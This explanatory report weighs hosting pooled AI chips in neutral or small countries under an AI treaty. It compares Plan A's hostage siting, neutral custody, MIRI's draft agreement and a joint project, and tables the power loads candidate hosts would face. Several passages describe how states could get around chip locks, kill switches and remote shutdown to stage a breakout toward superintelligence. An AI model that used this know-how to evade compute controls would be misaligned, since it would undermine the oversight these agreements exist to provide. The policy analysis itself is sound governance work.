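# Hosting pooled AI chips in neutral or small countries

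## What would it mean to put pooled AI chips in a third country?

Some proposals for an international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would gather most of the world's AI chips into a small number of facilities under constant inspection. If those facilities are in the United States or China, the two countries that lead in AI, the host government can take the chips back as soon as it decides to leave the agreement. A third country, perhaps a small or neutral one, might be a safer host, but it might also be easier to invade, threaten or pay off. No country has yet hosted chips on such terms, so most of the evidence comes from older cases, such as neutrality in war, foreign military bases and valuables that one state left in another's care.

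An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Operators install them by the thousand in data centers. Some designs are much faster than others, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts that capacity at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by the research organization Epoch AI of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports that Epoch AI expects the number to double about every nine months.

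Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, need many of these chips at once. Training sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it takes. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, companion to a 2025 book of the same name, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, even at an optimistic rate of use. At that rate, they would need six years for a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Ten thousand H100s could do it in about three and a half days if they worked together without losing efficiency. The chips also have to sit close together because each works on part of the same calculation and must keep exchanging results with the rest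 over links much faster than an ordinary internet connection.

This need for hardware gives states something they can monitor under an agreement. Algorithms are harder to monitor because anyone can copy one and a government can hide one on a memory stick. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists four reasons for monitoring computing power: developers cannot do without it, large concentrations of it are detectable, a state can deny others access to it, and inspectors can measure it.

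Rivals who distrust each other would still have to find the chips and check how they are being used. Data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000. Clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find, so a treaty that left chips scattered in small lots would be hard to check. Current chips also lack security features good enough for remote inspection, which is why the notes on If Anyone Builds It treat gathering them in declared sites as the only feasible option short of destroying them. Chips that governments have gathered in this way are called pooled compute.

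Gathering the chips also makes them easier to switch off or destroy if somebody attempts a breakout, which means leaving or breaking the agreement in order to use chips for forbidden AI development. Speed matters most, since the aim of a breakout, as Scher and colleagues describe it, is to create superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) before anyone else can step in.

The host state is the country where the pooled chips are kept. A third state is a host that is not one of the rival powers whose AI development the agreement restrains. For a deal between the United States and China, it could be any other country. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that such a deal would in any case depend on the cooperation of other countries that already have AI chips. A patron is a great power that protects, pays or pressures a host and might receive the chips from it.

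A host country has its own government, which can change its mind, and how much harm that could do depends on what the host controls. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, complains that the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which would put Chinese data centers in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, treats hosts as if they were plots of land. That is a fair complaint to raise against any siting plan.

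### Four layers of control

A government can control little of a data center on its own territory. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) warns that judging sovereignty by location can overstate control, which also depends on who owns the equipment and who supplies it. For pooled chips, it helps to consider separately who controls the land and buildings, the chips, the power and network supply, and the credentials and software needed to run the chips.

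The chips would sit on the host country's territory, so its law would apply at the site and its police would decide who can enter. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) notes that the home countries of the operator and the users can also assert jurisdiction over the site.

The chips can belong to someone other than the host country. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It leaves them in private ownership, and owners whose chips had to move to a larger site would keep using them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Foreign ownership can also involve the owner's government, since the United States and China both have laws that require their companies to answer official requests for data wherever it is stored. Ownership does little to prevent physical seizure, though, because police who control the gate can seize the machines in an afternoon.

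Power and network connections usually run through the host country's grid and cables. For Koopmanschap and Barten, one advantage of pooling is that an operator can cut power to every chip in a facility from a single point. They regard complete shutdown as the measure that still works when finer controls fail. A host that runs the grid can similarly cut power from outside the facility, unless the site generates its own electricity.

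Credentials and software are the passwords, cryptographic keys and low-level programs that a chip needs to do useful work. They can be kept far from the building that houses the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses two security features that some chips already have in some form. Secure boot lets a chip start only with software that carries an approved signature, and Confidential Computing keeps data unreadable even to the person running the machine. Other designs would make a chip stop unless some authority kept renewing its license. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips under Plan A would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time.

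An invented case shows how the layers conflict. Maren is an island state of 400,000 people that hosts 100,000 H100-equivalents. It owns the land, the buildings, the power station and the landing point of the undersea cable. American and Chinese companies own the chips and run them from abroad, and the chips start only with software that both countries' governments have signed.

Suppose a country called Maren hosts the chips. It can switch the site off whenever it likes, but it cannot easily use the chips itself. If a new government orders the site shut, an engineer can open a breaker at the substation, the police can turn off the backup generators, and every chip will stop. Suppose the same government decides a month later to train its own model, restores the power and sends police into the halls. The chips won't do useful work without valid signatures, which Maren doesn't have. Its engineers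 would have to defeat the locks on a hundred thousand chips, and they would then need training code, data, spare parts and people who have run a cluster of that size.

Suppose that Maren invites a patron in. The patron brings researchers and code. If its own companies designed or own the chips, it may also have keys to the chips' locks, or a hidden way around them. Scher and Thiergart (2025) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that even in a data center newly built in a neutral country, the parties would need confidence that no firm in the supply chain had planted a weakness in the chips. At the rate assumed in the notes on *If Anyone Builds It*, the patron could use the site to perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days, a hundred times the ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose for a training run. The other side would have those twelve days,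 plus however long the locks held, to respond. That margin shrinks if research continues, because the operations needed for a given level of capability have historically fallen by a factor of three each year.

This story also assumes better locks than exist today. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around technical safeguards on and around the chips until research has made substantial progress. The notes on If Anyone Builds It cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand a capable state acting covertly, and add that little seems to have been done since. If an agreement began soon, a patron inside the building should be assumed to have a good chance of getting the chips to work.

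### How the arrangement can fail

There are five main routes, and they call for different defenses:

- The host seizes the site. Its government takes physical control against the agreement and keeps the chips for its own use. This differs from a lawful exit, for which If Anyone Builds It's *Article XV* would require twelve months' notice and the supervised removal of the chips from the country that is leaving.

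- An outside army seizes the site. The attacker might occupy the whole country, or only the data center and the nearest airfield. A quick, limited seizure that leaves the other side to accept it or escalate is a fait accompli.

- The host hands the chips to a patron, under pressure or for payment. No truck has to leave the gate. The host can give the patron the use of the chips over the network while its own flag still flies over the building.

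- The host denies access. It turns away inspectors or owners, or cuts the power, without trying to use the chips itself. It might do this to win better terms.

- Somebody destroys the chips, by sabotage, bombing or accident. Some strategists want this threat to exist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which rivals answer any state's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage, and Plan A relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement in which each rival can destroy the other's chips if the agreement fails.

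For an agreement meant to prevent dangerous AI development, the destruction of a data center is a better outcome than its capture. Destroyed chips can't train AI, although their owners lose a great deal of money and the balance between the rivals may shift if most of the chips belonged to one of them. Seizure and handover both give working chips to people who shouldn't have them. Denial of access is harder to judge. If the power is off, the site is harmless for the moment. If the power is on and inspectors are shut out, nobody can tell whether a breakout has begun, and a nervous rival may decide to bomb the site.

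### Neutral, non-aligned, small and remote

People who suggest a third country often imagine one that is neutral, small and remote. These properties are separate, and each affects a different way the arrangement could fail.

A neutral state, such as Switzerland, stays out of other states' wars and military alliances by law or declared policy. Neutrality matters most for handover, because it gives the government a standing reason to refuse both sides. A non-aligned state stays out of the great powers' blocs by foreign policy, usually without a neutral state's legal commitments, and may trade favors with several powers at once. India, which helped found the Non-Aligned Movement, is neither small nor bound to stay out of wars.

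A small country here means one that is weak compared with the great powers. It has a modest population and economy, and its armed forces could not defeat a serious invasion. Many small states have chosen a side. Iceland, which has no standing army, is a founding member of NATO, the American-led alliance. Singapore belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement but lets American warships use its port.

A remote site is far from the rivals' forces and from large populations. Its distance would slow invaders, but also inspectors and rescuers. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspection teams should be able to reach any large cluster within twelve hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which would rule out some of the most remote places. Distance from cities would also spare civilians if somebody bombed the site. The notes on If Anyone Builds It do not require distance from cities,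 however, on the grounds that a data center can probably be shut down without much harm to its surroundings and that many already stand near cities. That reasoning applies to an orderly shutdown, but less well to a missile strike on a site whose host refuses to cooperate.

The host's small size causes the most trouble. A country with no AI companies, few chip engineers and a very small army cannot do much with a large stock of AI chips, which is the main reason to trust it with them, but it may also be unable to stop someone else from taking them. A country with weak AI capabilities and a strong military could in principle protect the chips, but a force that can hold off a foreign army can also hold off the agreement's own members when they come to enforce it. The choice would be easier if the chips ran only with keys from both rivals, because they would then be much less useful to anyone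 who seized them. Until that technology exists, the chips' safety depends heavily on the host's politics, its defenses and the powers that back it.

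## Who has proposed siting AI chips in third countries, and why?

The most detailed proposal for putting AI chips in other countries is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, the year after its widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Plan A is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The announcement, *AI 2040*, presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction.

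Daniel Kokotajlo and his team, who wrote Plan A, do not think it is likely to happen. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, gives their estimate for Plan A or something like it as 5 to 20 percent. Friedman gives a slightly lower range for the individual authors, 3 to 15 percent, and cites their estimate that the agreement would have roughly a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That risk matters to a possible host because Plan A would have it take in data centers that a foreign power may destroy if the agreement collapses.

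### Why Plan A needs chips that a rival can destroy

Plan A bans intelligence explosions, in which AI systems take over AI research and make it go faster and faster, and requires companies to publish what they do in their research data centers. It lets companies keep building data centers, so the stock of chips keeps growing. Kokotajlo wants the extra computing power for economic growth and for safety methods that might need ten times as much as ordinary ones.

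If the deal then broke down, the race would resume with far more hardware than before. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique of the plan, calculates how much this would speed up an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about a hundredfold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so it would be about 25 times faster in 2033 and about 600 times faster in 2040. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks in 2033 and perhaps a single day in 2040.

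Kokotajlo's remedy is to have the data centers built under the deal destroyed if the deal ends. This would put the rivals back roughly where they started, at least in hardware. Each country would also keep chips in cold storage, with about as much computing power as it had before the deal. Forethought notes that the threat of destruction does not cover these chips.

The destruction starts when one rival decides that things are bad enough and acts, knowing that the other will probably do the same to it; no automatic rule triggers it. Kokotajlo describes several possible triggers for that decision. A country might openly start an intelligence explosion and ignore every protest, or it might stop publishing, so that nobody could tell what its data centers were doing. The two countries might also fall out over something else, such as Taiwan. In that case, a host could end up with foreign troops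 on its territory over a dispute unrelated to AI or to the host.

### American chips in Mongolia, Chinese chips in Canada

China could in principle bomb American data centers now. Kokotajlo's example is Northern Virginia, just outside Washington. Chinese missiles landing there could easily start a world war, so a threat to fire them is either very dangerous or hard to believe. Plan A would put the new data centers where the rival can attack them without attacking its opponent's homeland.

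That is why the American sites would be in Mongolia, on China's border, and the Chinese sites in Canada, on the US border. Suppose American companies in Mongolia start an intelligence explosion and the US government refuses to stop them. Chinese forces cross the border and take over the sites, but the staff destroy the chips first so that China can't get them. The same then happens when the United States takes over the Chinese sites in Canada. Both countries lose a great deal of money, and neither has the new chips.

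For this to work, the rival has to reach the site before the owner can defend it. Forethought worries that a country planning to break the deal would prepare to airdrop troops around its data centers and disrupt the other side's approaching forces. It suggests keeping American forces away from American data centers and the whole area around the host country, with the same rule for everyone else. The best site is therefore close to the rival and far from the owner's army. Remote kill switches that rely on codes from the rival would serve the same purpose without troops, but Kokotajlo recommends foreign siting as well in case somebody finds a way around them.

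The weakest step depends on the staff, who Kokotajlo says would "presumably" destroy their own chips before the rival arrived. A surprise attack at night might leave them very little time to disable a hundred thousand chips, and they might hold off if they thought diplomats could still settle the matter. If they failed, China would have a working American data center, along with the codes that keep its chips running. The owners could build in a fast way to ruin the chips, but a saboteur could use it too.

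Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, said that if she were Canadian she might protest quite a lot against hosting the data centers. He replied that if Canada did not want them, the negotiators should pick a country that did, and that many governments would probably welcome the influence that came with them. A host could also ask for money or other concessions. Mongolia, which he describes as having no AI industry, might fear being left out of AI entirely. In return for hosting, it could ask to see what went on inside the data centers, and it might even own some of them.

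Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the plan's text, lists what other countries would get for following the rules: data centers on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. It treats these benefits as optional, calling them a nice gesture on the grounds that no other country can do much with AI anyway, and it gives these countries less than a real vote. That may be fair for most countries, but not for a host, because the siting scheme cannot start without one.

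Part ownership also conflicts with the purpose of the site, because a generous deal that makes a country more willing to host the chips also makes it less willing to let anyone destroy them. A Mongolian government that owned a tenth of the data centers, taxed the rest and sold them electricity would lose heavily if they were destroyed. It would have good reason to obstruct the Chinese troops, or at least to plead for more time to negotiate.

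It is also hard to pick a different country. A host for Chinese chips has to be somewhere American forces can reach first, and the United States has only two land neighbors, Canada and Mexico, along with some nearby islands. China has fourteen land neighbors, but no American president would send America's best chips to some of them, such as Russia and North Korea. A potential host that knew how few alternatives there were could charge a high price.

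### Hostages and neutral custody

Under Plan A, each rival keeps the use of its own chips but leaves them where the other can get at them, so the chips serve as hostages. Under neutral custody, a third state holds the chips for both rivals and neither can reach them, much as a bank holds the money in a disputed sale. The chips should survive a crisis and be handed over as the agreement specifies.

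Keeping chips in custody and using them as hostages call for opposite locations. If Maren, the invented island state, were in the middle of an ocean, thousands of kilometers from either rival's bases, it would be a reasonable place for custody, because an invasion fleet would need days to arrive and the other side would see it coming. But it would be a poor place for hostages, because if the chips there were American, China could not count on getting to them before the American navy did.

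If Maren were a short ferry ride from the Chinese coast, American chips there would make good hostages, since Chinese troops could land before the US government decided how to respond. But the site would be useless as a neutral deposit, because the same troops could take both sides' chips in a morning.

Hostage schemes and neutral custody also require different things of the host's military. In a hostage scheme, the host should stand aside when the rival's troops arrive, so a strong army or a powerful ally would be a drawback. A neutral custodian should resist, or at least hold out until help comes. A country that is easy to overrun from one side therefore suits a hostage scheme but not neutral custody, and advice to use "a third country" is of little use unless the type of scheme is also specified.

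Long-range bombers and missiles complicate the contrast because they can reach an island in mid-ocean. Both rivals could still be able to destroy chips in neutral custody there, even if neither could easily capture them. A strike on Maren would not hit the American or Chinese homeland, but it would probably kill people in a country that had broken no promise. If Maren held all the pooled chips, the attacker would also destroy its own. Plan A prefers sites that soldiers could walk into because it seeks a relatively bloodless way to get rid of the chips.

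Hostage siting also becomes harder as more countries catch up in AI, because it needs at least one host near each rival. Forethought asks where Europe's data centers would go if European companies reached the frontier. Presumably some would be within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer destroy all of Europe's chips by itself and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. In the worst case, China and Europe could carry out an intelligence explosion together, and the United States could not stop it. A neutral custodian can take in a third country's chips without needing new host locations, although it would have one more owner to satisfy.

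### Would either rival go through with it?

Fear of retaliation deters countries from launching nuclear missiles, but Forethought points out that in Plan A it would protect a country that breaks the deal. If the United States cheats, China can destroy the American data centers, but it has a reason not to because it expects to lose its own in return.

The losses from retaliation would also grow every year. A country that lost only its data centers could rebuild them quickly if it still had its chip factories and a large number of robots, so Forethought argues that those would have to be destroyed too. By the late 2030s of the scenario, they would make up most of the physical economy. China would also end up worse off than the United States. In the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35 percent of the world's computing power and China has 20 percent, but the United States has 80 percent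 of what is in cold storage and China has 8 percent. Mutual destruction would therefore take China from about half of the American total to a tenth of it. A Chinese leader who had just discovered an American breach might have a few days, possibly less, to decide whether retaliation was worth that.

When Rodriguez put a version of this to him, Kokotajlo replied that the cost is high on purpose, because he does not want countries destroying each other's chips over a tariff. He thinks they would accept the cost if the danger were bad enough. He also described a case in which they might not. After some years of the deal, American companies believe that they can build superintelligence safely. Other governments are uneasy, but not frightened enough to wreck their own economies, so the United States calls their bluff and goes ahead. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present course, because the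 world would have had several more years to prepare.

That is a good argument for slowing down, but it gives little support for siting the chips in a third country. The most likely breach is probably one that can be defended as safe. If the rival would not respond to such a breach, Mongolia will have accepted the risk of a Chinese invasion in exchange for a threat that fails when it is most needed.

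Forethought's possible fix is to program highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centers whenever they detect a violation, which would make the threat more believable by taking the decision away from people. But the host government would have to let a machine decide when to bomb its territory, and a parliament seems unlikely to agree to that.

Friedman also objects to the vulnerability itself, because valuable assets that are easy to take can tempt a country to seize or sabotage them early, or to destroy them in a false alarm. He contrasts them with nuclear forces that can survive a first strike, so a government can wait before acting. The data centers in Mongolia could not survive one. If relations worsened, China would have a reason to seize them before the staff were ready to wreck the chips. The American owners, expecting to lose the chips anyway, would have a reason to start the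 forbidden work at once.

The closest thing to an answer is again in the interview, where Kokotajlo accepts that destroying the chips would be very frightening and could still lead to world war, but thinks a fight over foreign data centers is less likely to do so than missiles near Washington. He is probably right, but this doesn't address Friedman's point about timing, because moving the chips next door to the rival is what makes a sudden seizure possible.

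*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, focuses on the disputes that would come before either side destroyed any chips. Plan A explains in great detail how each side could see and destroy the other's chips, but includes almost nothing on how they would settle a disagreement. The critique's main example comes from the scenario's account of 2031, when a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want to ban the work and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China agrees to a ban in return for an American one. International agreements usually offer a better way to settle disputes. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country does not win every time.

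The omission may be hard to repair. According to the critique, a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would happily give a third country the deciding vote. If the host had that vote, both governments would have a reason to try to buy it.

A co-author of the plan replied under the post that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had chosen the best option, but would gladly adopt a better design if someone had one. The co-author thought that even a loose arrangement, in which everyone can see the research and the major powers can destroy the chips, would be better than none.

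The critic answered that the looseness would keep governments from signing. The danger from AI is still diffuse and uncertain, while the deal would give a country's rival a definite way to cripple its economy, which the rival might use for reasons unrelated to AI. China might decide that it depended less on chips than the United States did and would gain an advantage if both lost them. China might also worry about an unstable American president. Nuclear powers have radar that shows when missiles are in the air, but the warning of an AI breakout might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A host has even more reason than the rivals to want a dispute procedure, because it would bear the consequences of a failed negotiation it took no part in.

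### Plans that keep the chips at home

Some plans avoid the problem of finding a host. Forethought leans toward starting with a ban on new data centers and new chip factories, while allowing slow progress in software. If that deal failed, the rivals would still have to spend years building hardware, and there would be no big new stock of chips to hold hostage. Governments could also add hardware later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy hardware they had already built. Kokotajlo, the best-known advocate of sites in Mongolia and Canada, does not regard those sites as essential. He said that he would be very happy with a plan like Forethought's, although he slightly prefers his own because nobody can uninvent an algorithm.

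The main alternative to siting chips in third countries is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, published in November 2025. It would halt progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. Each country would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities within its own jurisdiction. Large data centers could stay where they are if they accepted monitoring.

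The reasons for not moving the chips abroad are mostly practical. Large data centers are hard to hide, so other countries can confirm the list of them without anyone moving a chip. MIRI researchers also want people to keep using today's AI models, which is simpler if the same companies keep running the same buildings. Governments could not meet a 120-day deadline if they first had to find a foreign host and build there.

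The draft relies on detailed records rather than on locating the chips far away. Each country would give a central technical body a register of its clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips and any serial numbers, and would update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until the body certified their destruction. Neutral custody would need much the same records, because a host can't account for chips that haven't been counted. The draft also has rules for transfers between countries, so its members could later send chips to a third state if they found one they trusted.

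The weakness of keeping the chips at home is that a government could decide to use them. MIRI acknowledges that a country with chips might be able to build superintelligence quickly, whereas one without chips or factories might need a decade or more to rebuild. It is optimistic that good verification and a real will to enforce the agreement would stop rogue states. Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting the project by other means. That sounds workable against a small country, but against the United States or China it could mean an attack on a great power's home soil. Plan A proposed foreign sites to avoid such an attack.

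MIRI's plan is much easier to begin, because no third country has to accept a risk on the rivals' behalf and the chips stay where their power supply already is. Plan A has an advantage only if the deal fails, the rival is willing to act, and the staff wreck the chips in time. Neutral custody might combine some of the strengths of both, because the home government could not easily seize the chips and no rival's army would be nearby. But the third state would need a way to keep the chips if a great power wanted them, a problem that neither plan faces.

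### A joint project at a single site

Rival countries could run a data center together instead of watching each other's, an idea often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory on the border between Switzerland and France. *5 plan a scenarios*, a LessWrong post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, describes one version. The United States and China would gather all the chips used for training in one place and operate them jointly, and other major countries could take part.

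Monitoring would be easier because there would be only one site and every member would have people inside it. Unlike under Plan A, the members would not need to publish their algorithms for the whole world to check. But they would have to settle their disputes inside a shared organization, and each would be tempted to smuggle the best ideas home. The post names no host. It says that choosing the location would be difficult because physical control of the site would be very valuable.

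Hostage siting, in which each rival places its own chips near the other, cannot work for a joint project with a single shared stock. Any site close to one rival would give that country a chance to seize everything, so the project would need a host out of easy reach of both. CERN's long peace in Switzerland, which the project's name might bring to mind, is little evidence that a host could keep the world's largest stock of AI chips, because a physics laboratory holds nothing that an army would want to capture.

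## How much electricity would the chips need, and which small countries have it?

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts (GW) if they ran at full power together. By comparison, electricity demand peaks at about 31 GW in New York State and about 7 GW in New Zealand. A small country could therefore run only part of the world's stock, although almost any country could store chips that are switched off.

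### Working out the load

Three numbers multiplied together give the load:

number of chips × power per chip, including its server × facility overhead

An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself. The server around it needs more power for its ordinary processors, memory and network equipment. Epoch AI finds that facility overhead, which covers cooling and other building systems, adds 20 to 50 percent. To account for both server and facility, Epoch AI multiplies a chip's maximum draw by 2.5, which gives 1.75 kilowatts (kW) for an H100 in a working data center.

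According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, manufacturers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of them were running, since new chips take time to install. Dividing 30 GW by 20 million gives an average of 1.5 kW per H100-equivalent, which is less than an actual H100 needs because newer chips do more work per watt.

The power needed per H100-equivalent has fallen quickly at OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company had about 0.2 GW for 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW for 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is about 1.9, 1.6 and 1.1 kW each.

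At the average of 1.5 kW, 1 percent of the world's stock needs 0.3 GW, 10 percent needs 3 GW and all of it needs 30 GW. The whole stock would need 22 GW if every chip were as efficient as OpenAI's at the end of 2025, and 38 GW if every chip were only as efficient as OpenAI's in 2023. A host short of power could therefore run the newest chips and switch off the oldest.

Maren, the invented island with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would need about 150 megawatts (MW) for its data center. That would supply roughly 120,000 American homes, based on Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's load with household use. At the American average of about 2.5 people per home, Maren's 400,000 people would fill 160,000 homes. The data center would therefore use about three-quarters as much electricity as all of Maren's households would if they used electricity at the American rate.

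These loads are maximums. Data centers average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so the whole stock might average 18 to 24 GW over a year. But a grid has to be able to meet the maximum, so 30 GW is a sensible figure for planning. The factor of 2.5 may be a little high, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes a data center's total draw as roughly twice that of its chips.

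The load also depends heavily on when an agreement begins. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) puts the yearly gain in energy efficiency at about 40 percent. If both trends held, the load would nearly double each year, from 30 GW at the end of 2025 to about 55 GW at the end of 2026 and about 100 GW at the end of 2027. An agreement that halted chip production would stop this growth, but one that let it continue, as Plan A does, would keep needing more power.

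### What ten countries generate

Countries usually report electricity generation in terawatt-hours (TWh) per year. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing by 8.76 gives the average output in gigawatts. The generation figures below are approximate and cover recent years, and those for countries that rely on hydropower vary with rainfall. The last three columns compare the load with each country's total generation.

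| Country | Generation (TWh a year) | Average output (GW) | 1% of chips (0.3 GW) | 10% of chips (3 GW) | All chips (30 GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 620 | 71 | 0.4% | 4% | 42% |
| UAE | 165 | 19 | 2% | 16% | 160% |
| Norway | 155 | 18 | 2% | 17% | 170% |
| Kazakhstan | 118 | 13 | 2% | 22% | 220% |
| Switzerland | 70 | 8.0 | 4% | 38% | 380% |
| Singapore | 58 | 6.6 | 5% | 45% | 450% |
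| Paraguay | 45 | 5.1 | 6% | 58% | 580% |
| New Zealand | 44 | 5.0 | 6% | 60% | 600% |
| Iceland | 20 | 2.3 | 13% | 130% | 1,300% |
| Mongolia | 9 | 1.0 | 29% | 290% | 2,900% |

Only Canada, which is not a small country in most senses, generates more electricity than the whole pool would need. The chips would use more than two-fifths of Canada's supply, which homes and factories already use, so it would have to build many new power stations. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Norway would have to more than double their generating capacity.

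A tenth of the pool is a realistic load for Canada, and probably for the UAE and Norway if they had several years to add capacity. It would be a strain for Kazakhstan. Switzerland, Singapore and New Zealand would need dedicated plants (a typical nuclear plant produces about 1 GW). Paraguay is unusual because it exports a large part of its hydropower to Brazil and Argentina. It could send some of that to a data center instead, but its two large neighbors would lose a supply they are used to.

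Most of the ten countries could host 1 percent of the chips. Iceland could probably do so without building a power plant, since aluminum smelters use most of its electricity and closing one would free enough. Mongolia already imports power and would need a new plant even for 1 percent.

Mongolia generates too little electricity for Plan A, which would put American data centers there and Chinese ones in Canada. Epoch AI's import records suggest that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Sites as large as the current American stock of chips would need about 22 GW, some twenty times what Mongolia generates, so a power system would have to be built along with them. Sites as large as the Chinese stock would need about 3 GW, or 4 percent of Canada's output.

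Some third countries are already building on a large scale. The Emirati company G42 is building Stargate UAE for OpenAI, and the site is due to have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million in January 2028, according to Epoch AI's data. Two million is a tenth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, but it will be a much smaller share of the stock in 2028.

### Delay costs more than electricity

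Commercial builders care more about how soon they can get power than about what it costs, so a country with cheap hydropower is not necessarily the obvious host. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the value of the same 100 MW AI data center in ten countries. Only two, Canada and the UAE, are in the table above. The others are Australia, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

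The model adds up what the data center would earn over twelve years, plus its remaining value, and subtracts the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, staff and taxes. It also counts the months between project approval and first operation, averaging two cases: a site that waits for a grid connection and one that starts on its own gas turbines. In the United States, the data center is worth roughly $10 billion.

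A one-year delay lowers that value by $543 million, and doubling the price of electricity lowers it by $441 million. Building in a hot climate, where cooling takes more power, costs only about $60 million. Electricity matters little because the chips are so expensive. In the paper's baseline, electricity costs less than 5 percent of a US data center's yearly revenue.

The UAE ranks first, with a value about 3.5 percent higher than that of the second-place United States. Finland, Canada and India come next, and Germany is last. The order largely follows construction speed. A typical project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. One more year of delay would drop the United States to fifth.

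These results leave out the recent war between the United States and Iran, so Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran separate scenarios for it. In a short war, with a six-month delay, higher shipping costs, and insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year, the UAE falls about 1.7 percent behind the United States. In a long war, with a one-year delay and twice the insurance rate, it falls to sixth, 7.8 percent behind. They call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private, and they trust the general pattern more than any single figure.

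The model describes profit-seeking companies, but an agreement to restrain AI has other aims. Some of its supporters would be glad to see the chips idle for a year, but the chips' owners would probably want compensation. A 100 MW facility full of recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so owners of 3 GW of such chips would forgo about $6 billion each month the chips sat idle. Older chips would earn less, but the amount would still be large enough to affect the negotiations.

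To avoid those losses, owners would want the new site finished before they moved anything. At the UAE's pace, construction would take almost two years after approval and reaching full capacity roughly another year, not counting early planning and permits. During that time the chips would stay at home, where their own governments could seize them. Sites abroad would therefore offer no protection in the first years of an agreement unless the chips went into storage in the meantime.

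Builders can sometimes move much faster. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. That would be nearly enough for Maren, but a tenth of the world's AI chips would need more than twenty such projects. Large transformers are another obstacle. Manufacturers build them to order, and North American buyers now wait more than two years on average and sometimes five.

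The price of electricity should therefore matter little when the parties compare hosts. They could afford more expensive power if it came sooner or if nobody outside the country could cut it off.

### What a neighbor could cut off

A data center needs firm supply, meaning power that is available at any hour and in any season, and national totals don't show whether a host has it. Nuclear and gas plants usually provide firm supply, and so does hydropower with a large reservoir in a normal year. Solar power does so only with storage, and today's batteries run down after a few hours. Norway, Iceland and New Zealand all depend on rain and snow, so in a dry year their governments might have to choose between supplying the chips and supplying their own citizens.

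Pooled chips could be more flexible than commercial ones in a dry year. A company racing to train a model doesn't want to stop, but an international agreement could let the host cut the chips' power use when reservoirs are low. However, the host could also use a drought as an excuse to deny access.

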